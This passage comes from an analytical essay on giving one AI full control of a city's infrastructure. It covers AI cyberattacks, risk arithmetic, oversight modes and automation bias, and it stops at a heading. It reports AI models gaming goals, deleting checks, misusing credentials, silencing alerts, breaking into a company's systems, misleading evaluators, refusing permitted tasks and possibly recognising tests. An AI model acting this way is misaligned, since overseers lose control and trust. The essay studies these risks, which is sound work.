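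So far, attacks like these have done much less harm than the 2003 or 2025 blackouts. The US homeland security secretary told Congress in November that Iranian attacks had historically been local and done little damage to poorly protected industrial sites, according to Report's *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). One reason is that the attackers had to break into each target separately, and access to a water utility in Minnesota gave them no control over the power grid. A single AI with administrative access to both would remove that obstacle.

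### AI as the attacker

AI is making attacks faster. In October 2026, the American consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton published tests of AI models attacking a copy of a factory's control network in an isolated laboratory. The models achieved all eight goals the firm set, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*. In one run, a model went from the edge of the network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that, in another test, a model took control of a robotic arm and moved it within minutes.

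Firewalls and other defences slowed the models down or raised alerts, but the models often found another way. A skilled engineer could have done most of what they did, but one model did in minutes what used to take several specialists days.

Booz Allen has a commercial interest in this result. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises protection for industrial systems and says the firm has carried out more than 500 security assessments. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* reports that the firm chose the goals and the setting and did not name the models. It also reports that people approved every action that could have a physical effect. A real plant might be harder to attack than the laboratory, but it might also be easier, since many of the Polish sites still used factory-set passwords.

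Attackers have started using AI outside laboratories too. In May, Dragos reported that someone had used commercial AI, mostly Anthropic's Claude, to map the networks of several Mexican government bodies and identify a route towards a water system. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the controls. As of October, nobody had publicly attributed physical damage at any utility to an AI.

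### The case for an AI defender

These results also support giving an AI more power. If an attack takes 16 minutes and the security team takes half an hour to assemble, the team will arrive too late. An AI already monitoring every network could respond in seconds. It might also notice that a strange login at the metro and a changed setting at a substation were part of the same attack, which separate security teams could miss.

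Defenders also have less time to fix their software. In separate guidance on AI for cyber defence, ASD's ACSC (2026) warns that attackers are using AI to find flaws faster and exploit them sooner after finding them. It adds that finding a flaw makes an organisation safer only once someone fixes it.

Hostile governments can look for the same flaws. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* says that, by most assessments, China will match the hacking abilities of the most advanced models within about a year, if it hasn't already. Defenders can find flaws first by attacking their own systems. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, much faster than they could have without it.

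Thapa and colleagues point out that an attacker can try out an AI tool wherever it happens to work, while a defender has to show that the tool is safe, explain its decisions and wait for approval. Supporters of the proposal can reasonably say that every restriction on the defender adds to the attacker's advantage.

The argument for speed is strong, but how much access it justifies depends on whether the defender needs to isolate equipment, patch it or run it.

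### The right to isolate

Isolating a computer means cutting its connections so that an attack cannot spread. Isolation has to happen fast, and people can usually reverse it, so it is the best candidate for an AI to do alone. In its guidance on cyber defence, ASD's ACSC would limit autonomous actions to narrow, reversible ones approved in advance. The security software at the large Polish heating plant blocked the attack without any authority over the boilers.

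Even this right has drawbacks. Suppose an AI watches 100 sites and wrongly isolates each one once every 10,000 hours on average. That makes about 88 false alarms a year. They would be a nuisance at wind farms that keep generating when they lose contact, as the Polish ones did, but they could do more harm than the attacks if isolating a site stops a pumping station.

An attacker could also trick the AI into disconnecting every site. The city could let the AI disconnect only five sites an hour without approval, but then it would be too slow to contain a real attack on all 100. It would be better to build sites that can run safely on their own for a while, so that disconnecting many of them does little harm.

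Security software also needs deep access to the computers it protects, as CrowdStrike's did. That is a reason to limit how many critical machines any one security system covers, and to test its updates on a few machines first.

### The right to patch

Patching, which means changing software to remove a flaw, does require administrative access to the machine involved. The case for giving an AI wider rights is most plausible here, because an AI that found a flaw, wrote the fix and installed it the same night would give attackers much less time to exploit it.

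But fixes are often delayed for reasons other than access. The people who maintain a piece of software have to understand each flaw, write a fix and make sure it breaks nothing else. More AI help with writing and testing fixes would address that without requiring rights over a city's grid. Updating the equipment can also involve physical obstacles. Tellier said technicians have to update some refrigeration systems by plugging a USB stick into each device. The FBI and EPA warn that manufacturers no longer issue fixes for some old controllers, so utilities have to replace them or cut them off from other networks.

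Faster patching would also have done little against some recent attacks. American water utilities needed to take their controllers off the internet, and many Polish sites needed new passwords. An AI with read-only access could have listed the exposed equipment before the attackers found it, although someone would still have had to pay to fix it.

Patching rights can also turn the AI into a confused deputy. In another example from ASD's ACSC, an organisation lets an agent write to any file on its computers so that it can install patches. An insider asks it to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting records that might have exposed the insider. If the agent had only had permission to install one tested patch on named machines for one hour, it could not have deleted the logs.

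### The right to run everything

After a defender isolates a substation, someone has to reroute power to keep customers supplied. This requires operating rights over the grid, which the grid's own staff or AI already have. The defender can tell them which substation it has cut off.

Administrative rights over every service would also let an AI undo an attacker's changes everywhere at once. This could save hours after a large attack and is the strongest reason to want a defender with full access. But the water attacks suggest that this ability would often fail when the city most needed it. The attackers changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, so an AI connecting over the same network would have lost access along with everyone else. The harm to each utility depended partly on whether its staff could run the equipment by hand.

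A defending AI with full control would also become the most valuable target in the city. Attackers who took over an AI that could only isolate computers could cause serious outages for a day, but staff could reconnect the sites. If the AI ran everything, they would control the grid, the metro and the dispatch centre, along with the system meant to stop them. A city would be safer if its defending AI could cut the operating AI's connections but couldn't drive a train or reset a relay, because an attacker would then have to defeat two systems with different access rights.

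## Is there enough evidence to trust an AI with this access?

There is not enough evidence yet. As of December 2026, AI systems have shown great skill, but nobody has shown that they stay reliable in rare emergencies, or that their aims match the public's closely enough to make outside limits unnecessary. Current methods also can't measure the risk precisely enough to settle the question.

### The argument from superior capability

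If an AI runs a power grid better than the grid's staff, staff who overrule it will usually make things worse. In chess, for example, even a world champion who overrode a modern program would weaken its play. Supporters of full access conclude that operators should not hold back a system more capable than they are.

Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose an AI and an operator each choose between two switching plans, only one of which is safe. The AI picks the safe plan 99% of the time and the operator 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

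- AI right, operator wrong: 0.99 × 0.10 = 9.9% of cases
- AI wrong, operator right: 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.9% of cases

When the AI and the operator disagree, the AI is right 11 times out of 12. Suppose each disagreement pauses the work until an engineer checks both plans, which costs $10,000 in delay, and the unsafe plan would destroy a $1 million transformer. Over 12 disagreements, the checks would cost $120,000 and prevent a $1 million loss. Even though the operator is usually wrong, their objections are worth checking as long as each check costs less than about $83,000. In an emergency, a delay could easily cost more than that, which would make the supporters' argument much stronger.

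The calculation also assumes that the AI and the operator are pursuing the same outcome. "More capable" can mean more skilled, more reliable in rare emergencies, or better aligned with the public's aims. An AI could be far more skilled than its operators but worse than them in the other two respects.

### Skill at hard problems and at ordinary work

The evidence for AI's skill is very good. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can learn to solve unfamiliar environments. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes how Anthropic's Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a working computer operating system. An AI that can organise so much software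 work could plausibly help plan repairs across a grid and a metro.

Results on ordinary work are less impressive. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Against the employee standard, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

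Some of the models' faults would matter in a control room. They tended to rely on their first attempt, struggled to pick out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. An AI that favors its own work would be a poor judge of whether to follow an operator's plan or its own. Research for Epoch is very different from running a grid, so we can't use these scores to predict how often an AI would choose the wrong switch. They are better evidence that two models with similar benchmark results can differ greatly at real work.

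In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the AI commentator thezvi similarly writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user wanted. This is one writer's impression, but the weakness would be serious in a system that has to interpret an instruction such as "keep the hospitals supplied".

### Reliability in rare emergencies

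An AI's average performance is a poor guide to how it will behave in a disaster, because disasters are rare and differ from one another. Before the Iberian blackout, for example, engineers had designed the grid's automatic defences for a different problem. An AI that had learned from earlier blackouts could have been just as unprepared for this one.

The difficulty of a task may also change the way an AI fails. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, discusses a paper by Anthropic researchers that separates consistent errors from scattered ones. They use a standard formula:

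average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely the answers spread around that average. Suppose a grid needs to cut 100 MW of demand, and engineers ask two AIs, four times each, how much to cut.

| | Answers (MW) | Bias² | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 80, 80, 80, 80 | 400 | 0 |
| Second AI | 60, 80, 120, 140 | 0 | 1,000 |

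If an AI's answer is always 20 MW too low, engineers can correct it by adding 20 MW. No fixed correction works when the error varies from one answer to the next, and a single test might happen to produce an accurate answer.

The Anthropic researchers found that failures became more scattered as tasks got harder. They predict that future AIs will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable behaviour but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Kinne objects that the method needs a known right answer for every question, which open-ended situations don't provide. Kinne also argues that the researchers' advice to concentrate on accidents doesn't follow from their results.

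Even if the prediction is right, an AI with administrative access to a grid could still black out a city by accident, and its errors would be hardest to predict in the most difficult emergencies.

### A reliability record that hides power cuts

Developers and operators usually have to define what they want as a measurable goal. An AI system can meet that goal in a way that defeats its purpose, which is called specification gaming. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) describes a case in which an AI assistant was assigned to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved either action, and the assistant could not undo them.

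Infrastructure has similar loopholes. American electricity companies commonly report how many minutes a year their customers spend without power, usually leaving out interruptions of five minutes or less. Suppose the invented city tells its AI to keep this number as low as possible. One evening the grid is 20 megawatts short for an hour. Each home uses 2 kilowatts, so 10,000 homes must be without power at any moment during that hour.

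| Plan | Homes affected | Time off per home | Home-minutes without power | Home-minutes in the official record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off one group for the whole hour | 10,000 | 60 minutes | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Cut off 15 groups in turn | 150,000 | 4 minutes | 600,000 | 0 |

Sharing the cuts can be fairer, and a good operator might choose the second plan too. But the AI would choose it even if 150,000 short interruptions did more harm, by stopping lifts and restarting medical equipment across the city. Its managers would see a perfect score and might reward it.

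The AI needs only operating rights to do this. With administrative access, it could also raise the threshold on a relay to keep an overloaded line connected, which would prevent a recorded outage that evening but might ruin the line. It could also change the software that decides which interruptions count. The AI could do all of this without malice or any wish for power. The city could close the first loophole by counting short interruptions, but it would have to find the others too, and the AI would be searching through far more possible actions than the people who wrote the goal.

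OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes using other AI agents to search for bad behaviour in its models. These agents found cases of models deleting validation checks that blocked their progress, using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. In a separate case during real work, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, an office chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. If an agent in a grid control room misread an instruction in a similar way, it could silence the alarms.

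### What full access would remove

To cause a catastrophe, a misaligned AI with limited access would have to reach equipment outside its own account, defeat the safety systems, hide its actions from staff and stop them from cutting it off. If it had an independent one-in-ten chance of overcoming each obstacle, its chance of overcoming all four would be one in 10,000. Unimpeded access would remove all four obstacles from the start.

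In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, worries that an AI could move to computers its developer doesn't control, where nobody could turn it off. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, thinks such a takeover is unrealistic for now because the best models need huge data centres, and few places could host them.

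Thickstun's objection to the idea that an AI could escape over the internet is a good one, but it doesn't apply to this proposal. A city that gave an AI unimpeded access would already be supplying the computers the AI runs on, and the AI would administer the grid that powers them.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that AI models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called the episode unprecedented and attributed it to the models' extreme focus on a narrow testing goal. It also noted that it had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test.

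News coverage, such as *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), described the incident as an AI escaping control. Some experts reject that description. Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, told Gulf News that the agents did what their training had taught them to do and that OpenAI's security was "extremely lax". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who also advises OpenAI on risk, called the incident negligence.

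Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* makes the most detailed sceptical case. It argues that training had rewarded the agents for undetected cheating, and that OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and enormous computing budgets in a poorly secured setting. It compares such tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits. It also finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released AI models with reasonable safeguards.

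The sceptics may well be right about the causes. The gym-booking assistant did misbehave in ordinary use, but the harm was small. However, Anthropic gave Congress a similar explanation for intrusions by its own models and then backed away from it, according to a critic's list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* on thezvi. The company had said that a configuration mistake explained the intrusions better than misaligned goals did. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

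The sceptical reading is a reason to keep limits on an AI's access to infrastructure. If weak security and missing safeguards turned a badly chosen goal into a break-in, a city should not remove security and safeguards from an AI that runs its grid. Breakthrough Journal's reassurance applies only to models with reasonable safeguards.

Breakthrough Journal also objects to the idea of misalignment itself. People call an AI misaligned both when it obeys a harmful instruction and when it ignores a good one, and they disagree about whose wishes should count. The objection is fair against claims that an AI is aligned with "humanity", but a grid operator can still use the narrower test of whether the AI does what the people responsible for the grid intend.

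### Risk reports and outside reviews

Some developers now publish their own assessments of misalignment. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe to be very low but not fully negligible. METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI, reviewed the report and thought that some of its conclusions might be overconfident. The Opus 4 model could in theory be reasoning in a misaligned way without the tests making this obvious, though METR considered this unlikely.

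ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports that Anthropic has since raised its risk rating for frontier AI from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August. In controlled tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, its Mythos 5 model misled evaluators about the quality of its work and, when several agents were competing, shut down a rival. It also refused some permitted tasks that it judged unethical. Such refusals could be dangerous in critical infrastructure, because an AI that refused to cut off one district during a power shortage could bring down the whole grid.

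Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that appears only in certain situations.

Much of this reasoning would fail for an AI with unrestricted access. It could switch off the safeguards, and if it had permission to delete the logs, it wouldn't need hidden abilities to avoid detection. The case for trusting it would rest almost entirely on its aims, which are the hardest part to check.

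In METR's October 2026 review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards or alignment training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

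The review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto it or remove parts of it but removed nothing. METR had far more access for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers a different danger, the use of AI to speed up AI research. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

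A more capable AI would have a better claim to run the grid, but METR's main reason for thinking the current models are safe is that they are not capable enough to do great harm. An AI capable enough to justify the proposal would therefore need a different safety case.

### Evidence of good conduct

There is also evidence of good conduct. According to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 matched or beat its recent models on most measures of alignment. Outside evaluators, including METR, tested it before release. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra its best-aligned model and built a new test for it based on the Hugging Face incident. Many narrower systems, such as Google's data-centre cooling system, also have a useful record of working within limits.

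OpenAI's account of its alignment research includes a particularly encouraging result from a comparison of how models respond to warnings in tests and in real work. Models that often reason about what a test is for respected warnings more often in real work than in similar tests, though people might expect such models to behave better while being watched. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real work, so the tests are somewhat useful for comparing models.

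Comparing models is easier than proving that one is safe enough. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports Anthropic's concern that models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe. A model that recognises a test might change its behaviour or deliberately perform badly. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to escape human control, and that training may simply teach models to do well on alignment tests. She considers it hard to put a confident limit on the risk, even over a period of months.

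### How low would the risk have to be?

Suppose full access would earn a country $200 million a year more than a bounded design, and a catastrophe caused by that access would cost $100 billion. That is at least ten times the estimated cost of the 2003 blackout to the United States. Full access breaks even when the expected loss equals the gain:

$200 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.002, or 0.2% a year

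The figure refers to the risk that full access adds, because a bounded AI could also cause a catastrophe. It applies only if the country cares just about the average outcome. Most governments would probably want a wider margin before risking a disaster on this scale.

Statisticians have a shortcut, the rule of three, for finding how much evidence would show that the risk is lower than this. Call the yearly risk p. The chance of getting through n years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance has to fall to 5%, so that a clean record would be unlikely if the risk were really as high as p:

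(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3 ÷ p = 3 ÷ 0.002 = 1,500

The evidence would therefore need to cover about 1,500 system-years without a failure, where a system-year is one AI running one set of infrastructure for one year. This number depends heavily on the assumed gain and loss.

| Extra gain a year | Cost of a catastrophe | Break-even risk a year | Failure-free system-years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $10 billion | 2% | 150 |
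| $200 million | $100 billion | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| $200 million | $1 trillion | 0.02% | 15,000 |
| $2 billion | $100 billion | 2% | 150 |

Supporters can argue that the gain should include disasters the AI prevents. If full access prevented one $100 billion disaster every 1,000 years, it would be worth another $100 million a year. The break-even risk would rise to 0.3%, and the evidence needed would fall to 1,000 system-years. But supporters would also have to show that a bounded AI could not have prevented the same disaster.

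A safe AI could easily fail this test. If its true risk were 0.04% a year, one-fifth of the break-even level, it would still have about a 45% chance of causing at least one catastrophe over 1,500 system-years. If it caused one, the country would need a total of about 2,400 system-years to reach the same confidence.

Self-driving cars pose the same statistical problem on a smaller scale. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were as safe as American drivers. A company can build up such a record gradually because most crashes kill few people, but a country could not justify learning from catastrophes that cost $100 billion each.

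The risk could be below 0.2% even if no one can prove it. But a bounded design would provide much of the benefit, so the country can wait for better evidence at a cost of $200 million a year.

### Copies in many cities

Installing the AI in 100 cities for 15 years would provide 1,500 system-years, but the rule of three applies to that total only if failures in different cities are independent. Copies of one model share its flaws, and a cold winter, a bad update or a trick by an outsider could affect many of them at once.

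In the worst case, either all 100 copies fail in the same year or none do. Fifteen years without a failure then count as only 15 observations, which by the rule of three show only that the risk is below about 20% a year. The evidence would amount to between 15 and 1,500 system-years, depending on how many failures the cities share. A shared failure would also be a catastrophe in 100 cities at once.

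The developer would have to leave the AI almost unchanged for those 15 years. OpenAI warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. Refusing every update would keep the statistics applicable but leave known security flaws unfixed.

### Simulated emergencies

A simulator has the considerable advantage of skipping the uneventful years. If an AI is likely to cause a catastrophe only in severe emergencies, which happen once every ten years, the country needs to show that the risk is below 2% per emergency. By the rule of three, that takes 150 realistic emergencies without a failure. Engineers could simulate those in an afternoon and repeat them after every update.

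However, simulated emergencies can only reveal causes of failure that the simulator includes. Suppose the AI's true risk is 1% a year, and the simulator can reproduce the causes of 80% of that risk. Even if engineers find and fix all of those causes, a risk of 0.2% a year remains, which is exactly the break-even level, and simulating another million winters would not reduce it.

The AI may also notice that a test emergency isn't real. OpenAI tries to make its tests more realistic by having different models continue real conversations, with identifying details removed. For tasks that use software tools, another AI model imitates the tools' replies. Inconsistencies in those replies can reveal the test, and OpenAI expects newer models to get better at spotting them. A simulated power grid would have the same problem if its sensor readings were slightly more regular than real ones.

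Tests also need to cover long interactions. According to a November 2026 Anthropic paper, reported in Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, tests that use a single prompt may miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A city emergency can last for days and involve hundreds of exchanges, so a test of the AI's first response would leave out most of its work.

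### Past good behaviour

Years of good service under limits would be valuable evidence that an AI can work under limits, but weaker evidence of how it would behave without them. OpenAI points out that safeguards that block bad actions also reduce what researchers can learn about how a model would behave without them. For example, if a relay has always disconnected an overloaded line, operators cannot tell from the record whether the AI would have done so.

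Anthropic's August report raises the related possibility that misalignment depends on context and is harder to find than its researchers expect. An AI might perform perfectly for ten ordinary years, then behave differently in the first emergency in which obeying its operators conflicts with its target. Its record up to then would not reveal the problem.

Near misses could provide evidence faster. If minor failures were reliably 100 times as common as catastrophes, an AI with a 0.2% annual risk of catastrophe would have a near miss about once every five years. Fifteen system-years without a near miss would then be as informative as 1,500 without a catastrophe. This method is useful for equipment that wears out or overheats because engineers understand how small faults grow into large ones. Nobody knows the ratio for AI misconduct, and a misaligned AI that concealed its small failures would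 appear safer than it was.

### Human operators and insiders

Human operators also make catastrophic mistakes. In September 2011, a technician in Arizona missed a step while switching equipment at a substation. A major line disconnected, and the failures spread until about 2.7 million customers in the American Southwest and Mexico had lost power.

People with inside knowledge sometimes betray their employers, too. In 2000, a man who had worked for the supplier of a sewage control system in Maroochy Shire, Australia, took control of pumping stations by radio and released about 800,000 litres of raw sewage. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people on board.

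The fair comparison is between an AI and real human operators, who are also fallible. An AI does not get tired or drunk, and it has no debts for a criminal to exploit. Employers also accept far less evidence from new control-room engineers than 1,500 years of good conduct would provide.

Human operators need less individual proof partly because there is so much evidence about people in general. If a country employs 5,000 control-room operators, they accumulate 1,500 operator-years of experience in less than four months. Employers also understand people's motives and weaknesses fairly well, although they still miss some warning signs.

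How much proof is reasonable also depends on how much damage one person could do. Suppose 300 people have sensitive access to the invented city's services. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of sabotaging them and could do $50 million of damage. An AI with full access has the same chance of sabotaging them as each person but could do $100 billion of damage.

| | Chance of sabotage a year | Damage | Expected loss a year |
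|---|---|---|---|
| 300 employees | 300 × 0.0001 = 3% | $50 million | $1.5 million |
| One AI | 0.01% | $100 billion | $10 million |

The AI makes sabotage 300 times less likely, yet its expected loss is almost seven times higher. It would still pass the break-even test, because its risk of 0.01% is far below the 0.2% threshold. But showing that the risk is that low from experience alone would take about 30,000 system-years without a failure.

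The man in Maroochy Shire had access to one district's sewage pumps, and he could not stop the police from arresting him. The grid operator, the metro and the dispatch centre have never given any employee unimpeded access to all three services, so even an excellent staff record would not be a precedent for giving that access to an AI.

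## Could people supervise the system, or take control back?

People could supervise an AI's slower decisions, but they could not check a controller that acts in seconds across several networks. They could take control back only if they had kept practising the work, which people rarely do when a machine does it well for them.

### Checking a controller that acts in seconds

In the Iberian blackout, Spain lost its power lines to France 24 seconds after the first generators disconnected. An engineer who had to approve a response would have spent most of that time reading the request, with little left to evaluate it.

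Slower decisions can still be too numerous for people to check. Suppose the invented city's AI makes one change every ten seconds across the grid, the metro and emergency dispatch, and a proper check takes five minutes. The AI makes 360 changes an hour and one engineer can check 12, so the city would need 30 engineers on duty at all times, each of whom knows all three networks well. A single engineer checking 12 changes an hour at random would miss a harmful one about 97% of the time.

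Checking only the changes that people could not easily undo is more practical than checking every change. If there are six of those an hour, one engineer can check them all in half an hour. The city would have to define which changes are hard to undo, because an AI that sorted its own changes could misclassify a harmful one.

Even with enough time, the engineer may be unable to tell a good change from a bad one. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, explained why. Designers install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. The operator therefore can't check in real time that it is following its rules, and can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. But if human judgement was too poor to make those decisions, it is a doubtful standard for accepting them. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring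 "an impossible task". An operator who has to follow the details needs a computer whose methods and pace a person can follow, even if it is less efficient. For a city, this would mean giving up some of the speed that made a single AI attractive.

Bainbridge's argument doesn't hold for some decisions, because checking a plan can be much easier than devising one. An engineer who could not find the best of a million switching plans can still run the AI's choice through a standard power-flow calculation to see whether it overloads a line. But the calculation would not show that the plan cuts power to a gas compressor, and a single controller is supposed to manage such effects on other networks.

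### Modes of oversight

Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four modes of oversight. With a human "in the loop", the AI waits for approval before it acts. With a human "on the loop", it acts alone while someone monitors it and can interrupt. With a human "out of the loop", nobody takes part in routine operation. With a human "in command", people set the goals and safety limits and decide when the AI must hand a decision over.

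Approval and monitoring differ most when nobody responds. Under approval, nothing happens, and under monitoring, the action goes ahead. The right choice depends on how fast a task is and whether people can reverse a mistake:

| Task | Time available | Can people reverse a mistake? | Suitable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance supply and demand on the grid | Seconds or less | Usually | None in routine operation, within fixed limits |
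| Hold trains after a delay | Minutes | Yes | Monitoring, with power to intervene |
| Restore power after a blackout | Minutes to hours | Not always; a mistake can damage equipment or cause another blackout | Approval before each main step |
| Raise the limit on a protective relay | Usually hours or days | No, if the line or transformer burns out | Approval |
| Decide who goes without power in a long shortage | Hours or days | No | People set the priorities |

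None of these modes can catch mistakes that are both fast and irreversible. Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds, whatever the expense. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. An AI that can destroy a transformer in a second likewise needs an independent device to stop it. Even Sharma and Pursiainen's fully automated mode keeps predefined safety constraints and a fallback.

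### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Bainbridge, citing earlier experiments, wrote that even a highly motivated person can effectively monitor a display for only about half an hour when little happens on it. Alarms help, but they can fail too, as FirstEnergy's did in 2003. Some managers make operators keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a water main starts to leak, a controller speeds up the pump and the pressure stays normal. The operator sees nothing wrong until the pump reaches full speed and the pressure collapses.

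People also tend to trust an automated aid over other evidence, which psychologists call automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 1999 with students in a simple flight simulation. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reports that later research found the same bias in experts, and that neither training nor instructions have prevented it.

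AI agents produce a similar effect. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained a fault that an automatic check caught, and in the remaining two it contained a "silent" fault that passed the check. The instructions stated that a pass did not guarantee correct code.

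Participants missed 43 of the 71 silent faults with a recorded outcome. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers caught 57% of silent faults and beginners 17%, but people who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

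A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group contained six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Most participants were intermediate programmers, and a trained grid engineer might well do better. But an engineer watching a good AI would see thousands of successes between failures, which might make them less careful.

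Frequent approval requests can weaken human supervision. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which users who keep getting requests stop paying attention to what they approve. They blame the design of current agents, which produce plans, reasoning and records of their actions faster than anyone can review them. Their remedies include rotating staff and adding pauses at important decisions. Their position paper draws mainly on other people's research and does not test whether these remedies work in a control room.

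Supporters of full access can reasonably conclude that abolishing routine approvals would lose little. But the same evidence is a reason to value fixed limits more, because a relay protects a power line whether or not anyone is paying attention.

### How operators lose their skill

An operator usually takes over from a machine because something has gone wrong, so the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge pointed out that an experienced operator who has only monitored for years may have lost that skill. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but a sudden takeover leaves no time for that. She also worried that the automated plants of 1983 depended on people who had once run them manually, and that later operators would never learn how.

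Some evidence that this happens comes from medicine. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopy at several centres where doctors began using AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. After the AI was introduced, doctors found an adenoma in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' effort could explain some of the fall.

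In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent practice predicted performance on a manually flown approach better than total flying experience did. Another study found that pilots who relied on automation kept their hand-control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. If grid operators are similar, they will still remember how to close a breaker after they have forgotten how to work out which one to close first.

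Gan and Gan also built a mathematical model of an organisation that pays for both an automated checker and human practice. A better checker makes each hour of practice less valuable while the checker is working, so the organisation buys less practice. In their numerical example:

| | Least informative checker | Most informative checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
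| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

The better checker still catches more errors on average unless it is out of action more than about 19% of the time. Buying less practice is therefore reasonable if all errors matter equally. But in a city, a storm or an attack could disable the AI just when mistakes were most dangerous. The numbers come from assumptions about a generic checking task, so they illustrate how dependence can develop but can't be used to predict a grid operator's performance.

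Regulators in some industries require practice for this reason. An American reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to keep an active licence, and one who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before resuming. Simulators can supply some of the practice, but Bainbridge noted that they cannot reproduce faults nobody has thought of. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may require the most spending on training.

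### New York's warning about dependency

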